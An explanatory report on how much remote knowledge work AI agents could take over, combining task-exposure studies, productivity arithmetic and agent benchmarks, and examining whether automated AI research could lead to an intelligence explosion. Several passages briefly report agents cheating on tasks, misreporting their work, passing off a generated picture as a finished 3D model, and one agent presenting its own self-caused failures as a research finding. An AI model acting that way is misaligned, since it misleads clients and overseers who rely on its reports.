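# How much human work AI agents could do, and whether AI could outpace human intelligence

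## The two questions and the terms they use

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, files and program code. Such agents raise two questions. The first is how much human work they could take over, especially work done at a computer. The second is whether AI systems assigned to build better AI could speed up their own progress until they pass human ability. The questions are linked because building AI is mostly computer work, so an agent that could replace any programmer or analyst could also do much of the work of building agents.

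Arguments about both questions often go wrong because people use the same term to mean different things. "Automation" may mean that a machine can do a task, or that a firm has stopped paying a person to do it. "Recursive self-improvement" is used for several things, some of which have already happened and some of which may never happen.

### Models, compute and agents

Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Developers train the model through deep learning instead of writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains the method. Data passes through many layers of simple connected units, and when the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the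 connections (the "weights") so that it does a little better next time. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming languages and much else.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a vast and varied body of text, pictures and sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adapt the model for use. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. Automatic checking is easy and fast in mathematics and programming but much harder for work such as giving a client tactful advice, which is one reason to expect AI ability to grow unevenly across kinds of work.

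Inference means running the finished model, and each run costs money. For Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, developers pay $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Spending more on inference can also improve the answers. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to this technique together with post-training.

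Compute is computing capacity, which includes chips and the software and infrastructure needed to run them. An AI company uses its compute for training new models, for experiments and for inference. While a chip is training a new model, it can't also run AI workers. The supply of compute bears on both questions because it limits how many AI workers can run at once and how many AI research experiments human or AI researchers can try.

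A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap it in software (the "scaffolding" or "harness") that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results to it. Suppose an agent has to find out why two totals in a company's books don't match. The model writes a command to open the ledger, and the harness runs the command and returns the contents. The model reads them, finds a payment that appears twice, writes another command to look up the original invoice, and continues until it has an answer or gives up. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent by this loop, in which it takes in observations, keeps track of the state of the work, decides, acts, and adapts to the results. A fixed script that downloads the same report every Monday doesn't adapt, so it fails when the website changes.

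What an agent can do depends on its tools. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a tool may be a calculator, a scientific simulation or a whole desktop computer. An agent with a desktop computer can in principle open any program an office worker can. Agents can also keep running after they finish a request. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act.

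### Tasks, jobs and replacement

A task is a unit of work with a product, such as a reconciled bank account or a tax return. A job is a set of tasks that one person is responsible for. Agents could most readily take on tasks in remote knowledge work, which is work whose inputs and products are digital, so a person could do it entirely from a computer.

An imaginary accountant at a furniture maker works forty hours a week. She spends sixteen hours matching bank statements to the ledger and chasing discrepancies by email, eight on a tax filing and the monthly report, and six on memos and video calls. Those thirty hours are remote knowledge work, because everything she receives and produces is a file, a message or a call. The other ten hours are not remote, because she spends them counting stock in the warehouse, walking an auditor round the factory, and talking in person with the owner about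 a loan that he is nervous about.

Whether a task counts as remote knowledge work depends on its form, not on how hard it is for a machine. A video call with an angry supplier counts, even if an AI might handle it badly. Signing off the accounts electronically also counts, even where the law reserves the signature for a qualified person. Remote knowledge work is thus an outer limit on what an agent without a robot body could take over, and how much of it AI can actually do is a separate question. Agent makers are targeting this work. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* gives the examples of researching and drafting a memo, carrying out due diligence before a board presentation, and marking up a folder of contracts.

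Between a good test result and an empty desk there are four different claims, which public discussion tends to run together:

1. AI could do the task.
2. AI could do it cheaply enough to be worth using.
3. A firm does use AI for it.
4. A worker is replaced.

A claim about what an agent "could do" needs to specify a success rate and a setting. An agent that reconciles a tidy sample ledger nine times in ten may do much worse with the furniture maker's real ledger, where half the invoices are misfiled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap": AI systems tend to do better in tests than in practice, because tests leave out much of the mess of real work.

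The cost of using an agent includes paying people to check its work, as well as the price of tokens. If an agent drafts the monthly report in ten minutes and the accountant then needs three hours to check it, the saving depends almost entirely on the checking. Some definitions of ability include cost. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count research as "automatable" only when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost. That is a sensible bar for an economist, but it means that a falling price can make work automatable without any change in what the AI can do.

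People may keep doing some work even if AI does it well and cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues note that people could keep their jobs in research because new methods spread slowly or because regulations require human workers. The same applies to accounts, where the furniture maker would have to give an agent access to its bank records, change its procedures, and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

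Replacing workers is a further step, and AI's ability alone doesn't determine whether a firm takes it. If AI took over all thirty of the accountant's remote hours, ten hours of work would remain. A firm with four such accountants would have forty hours of human work left, enough for one of them. The firm might keep only one, or it might keep all four and give them work that nobody had time for before, or cut its fees and win more clients.

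Anthropic's engineers show that AI can do much of the work in a job without replacing the people who hold it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were producing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. AI had taken over most of the writing of code, once the core of the job, and the engineers had moved to directing and reviewing. Meanwhile, the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Most employers are growing far more slowly, so this is not a forecast for other occupations, such as accounting. But it does show that automating most of a job's central task doesn't necessarily eliminate the job.

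### From automated research to superintelligence

Anthropic divides the work of making a leading AI model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Nearly all of this is remote knowledge work, but building data centres and making chips are not. A training run also takes months of machine time, however clever its designers are.

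*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why AI research might be automated sooner than most work. The research is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and whoever automates it gains a large competitive edge. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have announced that they aim to automate AI research, so they know the work well and have a stake in it. The argument about measurable success seems the strongest of the four. An agent trying to speed up a training program can find out within hours whether it succeeded, while the furniture maker's accountant may wait a year to learn whether her advice about the loan was good.

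If AI does take over AI research, four further ideas come into play, and none of them entails the next.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the loosest of these terms. In its broad sense, it means that AI contributes to the design of better AI, which contributes more in turn. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used it this way in May to describe AI that was helping to speed up AI research at Anthropic. A month later, *When AI builds itself* used the term in a much stronger sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and stated that "we are not there yet". The two statements are compatible because they use different definitions. Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they preferred to avoid the term. The broad sense is the more useful one to keep, since the strong sense already has a plainer name. It sets a low bar, though. Better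 computer chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips, without causing runaway improvement.

*Full automation of AI research* means that AI can carry out every part of the research, including choosing what to work on. AI can help with parts of the research for years without reaching this point. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude is still far behind skilled people at choosing goals, even where it matches or beats them at running an experiment that someone else has specified.

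An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965, thought it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not. If each generation of AI doubles the effective research workforce, but each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, then each generation takes 1.5 times as long to arrive as the one before. Progress slows down even though no human is involved. Shortages of compute or data, or steps that take a fixed amount of time, could have a similar effect. Whether ideas do get harder to find that quickly has to be measured.

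Definitions of an intelligence explosion also differ. Chan and colleagues define it as the compression of years of progress into months. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a curve on which AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time, which is possible in equations but not in any physical system. They reserve "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. People who disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion may therefore expect the same events if one means the infinite version and the other the compressed one.

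Chan and colleagues concentrate on the *software-driven* intelligence explosion, in which all the improvement comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed. They focus on this version because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on factories and construction that take years.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion could end before reaching it. Some kinds of improvement have low limits. For example, if a piece of software already uses a chip at half its possible efficiency, improving that efficiency can make it at most twice as fast. The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with improving algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy pays for, and in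 their model the first can improve rapidly while the second do not. AI would then become superhuman at designing AI, while an accountant's work, for example, would change little. Superintelligence could also arrive through decades of steady progress, without an explosion.

### What agents can do as of December 2026

The newest agents can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems, and they can work in very large teams. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that would take a human expert hours to days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, and sometimes more than a thousand, in the company's own testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The team effort described in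 most detail is in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), where Martin and colleagues set one lead agent and 999 helpers to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The team finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher to steer it; the first such proof, published in September, had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. However, the 1,000 agents started with a list of 60 statements that marked out the route and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. The job also divides into parts that a machine can grade, unlike most office work. Results on ordinary paid work are more mixed but improving fast. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Chan and colleagues also note that agents still sometimes disobey instructions,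 cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and then a person has to step in.

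## How many tasks could be done by AI in principle

To estimate how much work AI could do, researchers usually rate every task on an official list. The standard list is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which divides about 900 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. A person or an AI model rates each task by a fixed rule. A common rule gives 1 if AI could halve the time the task takes, ½ if AI could do so only with extra software, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the ratings within each occupation, usually giving more weight to tasks that are central to the job or fill more of the week. This average is the occupation's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. The researchers then combine the occupations' scores, weighting each occupation by its number of workers or by their pay.

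Suppose a rater scores the furniture maker's accountant, giving 1 to her sixteen hours of matching bank statements, ½ to her fourteen hours of filings, reports, memos and calls, and 0 to the ten hours she has to spend in person. Her exposure is (16 + 7) / 40, or 57.5%. Many studies report how many people work in occupations that are more than half exposed, and she would be counted among them. If the researchers give no credit for software that nobody has built yet, her exposure drops to 40%, and she and every other accountant with the same score would no longer be counted, even though neither AI nor accounting has changed.

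### Work that people can do from home

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a study unrelated to AI, sorted all US occupations by whether people can do them entirely from home. It found that 37% of jobs can be done this way, and that they pay better than average, accounting for 46% of all wages. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman see 37% as an upper bound. The figure is a rough estimate of the share of jobs that consist wholly of remote knowledge work.

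An all-or-nothing count leaves out the remote hours inside other jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used an AI model to identify which of 17,951 O\*NET tasks need a physical body. The model picked 43.9%, which leaves about 56% that people could do mainly by digital means. That share counts each task once, no matter how many people do it, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37%. Still, the two studies together suggest that an agent without a robot body could do at most very roughly half of US work.

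In an article for the economists' network CEPR, Dingel and Neiman warned against treating their share of jobs that can be done at home as a share of output, since those jobs often depend on jobs that can't be done there. The same warning applies to AI agents, because even if an agent plans deliveries perfectly, someone still has to load the van.

### The 2023 ratings

The best-known ratings of AI itself come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by OpenAI researchers that dates from the months after ChatGPT's release. The paper counted a task as directly exposed if a person using a language model through ChatGPT could do it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. A second category covered tasks for which the model alone would not meet that standard but software built on top of it could.

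Human raters put 15% of tasks in the first category and 47% in the two combined. GPT-4 rated the same occupations and put the shares at 14% and 56%. Giving half credit for the second category, the researchers estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half, and these two figures made the headlines. The human ratings also implied that only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model by itself, but up to 49% did with added software. The later version of *GPTs are GPTs* in the journal *Science* puts these last two shares at 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

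AI can halve the time a task takes without being able to do it alone. If it cuts the accountant's eight-hour report to four hours, she still works four hours on it. Eloundou and colleagues reported that, in their own checks, the 50% rule picked out roughly those tasks where the model could do the core part or nearly the whole. If so, the tasks AI speeds up and the tasks it can do alone overlap more than the rule suggests. However, they only judged what the model could do and did not test it on the tasks.

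The human and machine raters also agreed less than it seems. They gave the same answer about whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time. But each said "no" to about 85% of tasks, so two raters answering at random in those proportions would have agreed on about 75%. The correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.22. They agreed much more about which occupations were exposed than about which tasks were, because many of the errors cancel out when task ratings are averaged for each occupation.

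These ratings describe the AI of early 2023. Under the rule, raters imagined a model like those then available through ChatGPT, which couldn't run a computer for hours as today's agents do. Economists still rely on the ratings. For example, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses them to sort occupations when tracking employment.

### Why newer ratings disagree

Applying the same rule with a newer model doesn't reliably bring the scores up to date, because the results depend heavily on which model is used. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed,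 and Gemini rated them as much less so. All three models came out in 2025, so the spread reflects differences in how they rated AI's abilities, not progress in AI.

AI raters agree much more when the questions are more concrete. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked which tasks developers could train an AI to perform through reinforcement learning. Their main AI rater scored eight features of each task, including whether a program could check the result and whether developers could simulate the setting cheaply. When two other AI models rated the same tasks, their occupation scores correlated with the main rater's at 0.965 and 0.971. Part of this agreement probably comes from physical tasks, which automatically score zero and which the models rarely disagreed on. On this index, the average occupation scores 29 out of 100, data entry keyers 76 and dishwashers zero. The scores measure how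 suitable the tasks are for training, so a 76 doesn't mean that AI can do 76% of the job. But they identify occupations that the 2023 ratings largely missed, such as power plant operators, who write little but whose results are easy to check.

Estimates also depend heavily on which tools raters assume the AI has. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026) replaced the chatbot assumed in 2023 with an agent that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office programs, but has no special connections to the firm's internal systems. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, rated 18,796 tasks with access to passages from recent news and research about AI. Six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, but they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the category for those that need more software or image understanding, compared with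 41% for GPT-4.

How much credit that category gets matters more than almost anything else. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated how many US workers are in occupations that are more than half exposed:

| Credit for tasks that need more software or vision | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

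The first column runs from about 4% of workers to about 57% without a change to the rating of a single task.

Mouchel and colleagues regard the amount of credit as a choice that data can't settle. That seems right for a count of what AI can do today. But the credit in a count of what AI could do in principle depends on whether anyone will build the missing software, and evidence does bear on that. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models might help build the tools they lacked. Agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, so missing software is a weaker barrier than it was, although a firm still has to give the agent access to its records. The full-credit row is therefore the better guide to what is possible in principle.

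The 2026 ratings come from small models, each able to run on a single chip, which may misjudge what the largest models can do. The result also depends heavily on what the models are told. When the researchers removed the background passages, the facts about working conditions, and the instruction to find the slowest step in each task, the half-credit count rose from 39 million workers to 69 million.

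### What people already use AI for

Records of how people use AI avoid some of this guesswork. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's economists matched conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and used the matches to calculate each occupation's "observed exposure". A task counts if enough people use Claude for it at work and it was feasible according to the 2023 ratings. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do together with Claude get half. An occupation's observed exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

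The 2023 ratings suggest that AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure in those occupations is 33%. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Occupations with no observed exposure, such as cooking and lifeguarding, employ 30% of US workers.

A low score can mean that AI can't do the work, but it can also have other causes. The 2023 ratings marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, yet the economists never saw Claude do it. They think the rating is correct, and that legal limits, software requirements or the need for human checks can hold back use in such cases. People may also be using a competitor's product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that scores built from usage records mix what AI can do with who uses the platform. Observed exposure also can't reveal tasks that the 2023 raters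 wrongly thought were out of reach, because the feasibility filter excludes them.

AI may also fail at tasks people use it for. Anthropic's January 2026 report therefore weighted each task by how often Claude succeeded at it and by its importance in the job. Claude still covered large parts of some occupations, including data entry and database design.

A third approach is to ask workers. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do *entirely on its own*, a much stricter standard than halving the time. Their answers generally fell between observed exposure and the 2023 ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least fifteen years' experience estimated the share AI can already do at about ten percentage points less than people in their first year of work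 did, often because they thought AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the situation. Unlike the usual raters, these respondents know both the work and the tool, but they aren't representative of workers in general. About 30% work in computer and mathematical occupations, against 4% of US workers, and the survey presumably misses people who stopped using Claude because they found it useless.

### From tasks to productivity

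In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) turned such counts into a forecast for the whole economy. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) is approximately the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each.

He started with about 20% of US tasks exposed to AI and assumed that about 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, which gives about 4.6% of tasks. The 23% came from research on computer vision (software that interprets images), not language models. The abstract of an early draft, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024), put the total gain at no more than 0.71% over ten years. Dividing 0.71% by 4.6% gives an average cost saving of about 15% on each affected task.

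Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. He expected AI to do worse on tasks where success depends on context and has no objective measure. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings partly support him, since ease of checking was among the features on which tasks scored lowest.

The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends on three inputs, which describe a tool that helps with a few tasks. The inputs would be different if a firm could hire an AI agent much as it hires a capable remote worker. The table changes one assumption at a time. The 80% is assumed, and the 46% is Dingel and Neiman's share of wages. The 50% saving is roughly what a firm would get if labour made up a little over half of its costs and an agent did the work for a tenth of the wage.

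| Assumptions | Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Most exposed tasks are profitable | 20% | 80% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| All home-based work is exposed too | 46% | 80% | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| Agents also cost a tenth of the wage | 46% | 80% | 50% | 18.4% |

The last result is 26 times the first. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, and the simple product is too low when savings are this large. The gain would be about 23% if the economy needed its tasks in fixed proportions, and about 29% if people kept spending the same share of their money on each kind of work. Both figures assume that everyone whose work the agents take over finds other, equally productive work.

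All these gains also require firms to adopt the agents within the ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) added to Acemoglu's framework an adoption timeline based on how quickly comparable technologies spread.

The share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate is the least certain of the three inputs. It depends on how often an agent finishes a job to a standard someone would pay for, and the way to find out is to give agents real projects.

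## Whether AI agents can finish real jobs of work

Freelance marketplaces are a good source of test projects because each job comes with a written brief, a price and a professional's finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used such projects to test whether agents could do a whole job, from the brief to the final files.

### Freelance projects

The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The resulting 240 projects covered 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on them, at a total price of about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

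An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer and hands in a finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's product and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's product as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's product at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy the items and still look amateurish, so the evaluators now judge each product as a whole.

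Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because agents failed nearly every project at first. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

| Score published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
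| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November scores come from Anthropic. People also cite an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.

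Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back for revision. The Center added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. All three models in the July test had these advantages, yet Fable 5 finished nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, though with three times the budget.

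That budget affects whether the agent is worth hiring. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted product would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a project done by a person. Most projects stayed under the cap, so the actual cost was lower. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each accepted product would cost at most $363 under the same cap. Neither figure includes the time the client spends working out which products to reject.

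### Which projects succeed and which fail

When the test began, the few successes were mostly in audio work (such as separating a voice from its backing track), logos and advertisements, report writing, and data collection. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes "child-like". In 35.7%, the agent left something out, such as the end of a video. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way.

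By July, the failures were often harder to spot. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude when viewed closely. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen, untextured mass. The Center for AI Safety thought none of the three Fable 5 products it showed would pass as finished work.

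Human judges are difficult to replace with AI because an evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch the bathroom trick. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to match the human pass rate on four earlier models, then ran it on two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Automated scores may therefore be useful for comparing models while greatly exaggerating how much of the work they can do.

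The Center blames agents' weakness at operating professional software, both when they do the work and when they judge it. But improvement at using software can't fully explain the latest jump. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer, Anthropic reports 87.2% for Opus 5.5 and 89.3% for Fable 5.2, yet Fable 5.2 finished almost twice as many freelance projects. Anthropic also calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects, 3D scenes and animations, which make up a good part of the freelance test. If that caused the jump, the score for an accountant's work may have risen much less.

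In July, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, measured by the time a human had needed. Measures such as METR's time horizon are based on the assumption that it falls. Agents still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to finish some artwork and code that would take a person hours. With projects this varied, the kind of work probably affects success more than the amount.

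### Office work judged by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, draws its tasks from occupations instead of marketplaces. It covers 44 occupations, the highest-earning of those that are mostly digital in each of nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals in those occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files to work from, and the expected product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

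For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, though Grok occasionally identified itself by name. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so the ratings depend a good deal on individual taste.

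Work that loses to an expert's can still be useful. The researchers had other experts review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and they rated about 29% of its products bad or catastrophic, including 3% that would have been dangerous or harmful in real use. In another 23% of the ratings, the expert disagreed with the first verdict and preferred GPT-5's version. The rest were acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, but by these ratings roughly 80% of its products were at least usable.

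Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what a firm would save if an expert let the model try once, checked the result, and redid the work from scratch if it wasn't good enough. The expected cost of a task is

model cost + review cost + (1 − *w*) × human cost,

where *w* is the model's win rate. A human expert cost $361 per task, a review cost $86, and GPT-5 itself cost less than a dollar. With *w* at 39%, the total is about $307, a saving of 15%. GPT-5 on its own was 474 times cheaper than the expert, and nearly all of that advantage disappeared in checking and redoing. For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, using the model cost more than ignoring it.

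Under this formula, even if a model never lost to the expert, the firm would still pay about $87 per task, or 24% of the expert's cost. The largest productivity gain calculated earlier from Acemoglu's framework assumed that an agent does the work for a tenth of the wage. Better agents alone would not cut the cost that far, because reviewers would also have to spend much less time checking. Practice would save some of that time, as reviewers learn what a model tends to get wrong. But checking less is only safe if bad mistakes are rare, and the formula leaves out the cost of a catastrophic one.

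These results describe the models of 2025. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models. It uses GDPval's tasks but compares the models' work with one another's, not with an expert's. It reports Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, on a scale fixed by giving a DeepSeek model 1600, so it would beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. The ratings don't show whether either model would beat a professional, because they would be the same if all the models on the list were better than professionals or all worse.

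How models rank depends on the type of work. Fable 5.2 finished nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but its GDPval-AA rating of 1830 was slightly lower, a difference within the margin of error.

### Harder tests from 2026

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) presents a test that more than 250 industry experts helped build. It has over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, each with an outcome that a program can check. For example, agents must lay out a circuit board from a diagram in one task and turn a company's annual filing into a structured set of accounts in another. When the test came out in June, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks on average.

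The newest scores, from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, cover a public set of 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed the most, 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. These scores aren't comparable with the 1% pass rate from June, five months earlier, which was an average over many agents on the hardest tasks alone. With partial credit, Gemini scored 77.4%, so it earned a little under 60% of the credit on average on the tasks it failed. An agent that gets most of a tax filing right may save an accountant some time, but she can't submit the filing without correcting it.

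Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, got similar results when it tested agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the tests in November with six models, and none met the standard for an employee.

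Epoch's test understates progress in one way. The staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and they now partly automate that step in their own work. If they retire each task once AI can do it, the score will stay low as long as some tasks still need people. A more informative measure would be the share of the staff's week that the retired tasks used to fill.

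### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Newer models show a similar spread. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, with the spreadsheet test also taken from Snorkel AI's site:

| Test | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 20.8% as good as the professional's |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional workflows with checkable outcomes | 42.6% passed, 73.1% with partial credit |
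| MBABench 2.0 | Building financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% passed |
| Epoch's own tasks | Work that its staff do regularly | 65% of requirements met, no product ready to use |

The supplied context accounts for some of this. GDPval's requests specify where to find the data and how to format the product. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing such guidance, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble identifying what it needed. Epoch's tasks require agents to gather more of the context themselves. Accountants rarely get requests as complete as GDPval's, so the higher score would apply to their work only if their employers wrote such a request for every task.

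How well agents do also depends on the type of file they have to produce. Most GDPval products are documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound, where the agent has to look at or listen to its own work to find mistakes. Even slides caused trouble in 2025. When the researchers added instructions that made GPT-5 inspect its pages as images, the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. They also made some changes to the software around the model, and the results suggest that a low score can partly reflect a poor set-up.

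Project size also matters, though not simply because of the number of hours involved. A freelance project often has several products that must fit together, such as a floor plan, a furniture layout and pictures of the same room, and one bad piece can lead the client to reject them all. GDPval tasks usually require a single file. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, which did not happen on the Remote Labor Index, probably because longer tasks in a set of mostly similar office tasks have more chances to go wrong.

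A human freelancer can usually show the client a draft and ask questions. Agents on GDPval get one attempt, without hearing back from the person who wanted the work. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI critic can send work back, but it may miss what a client would notice.

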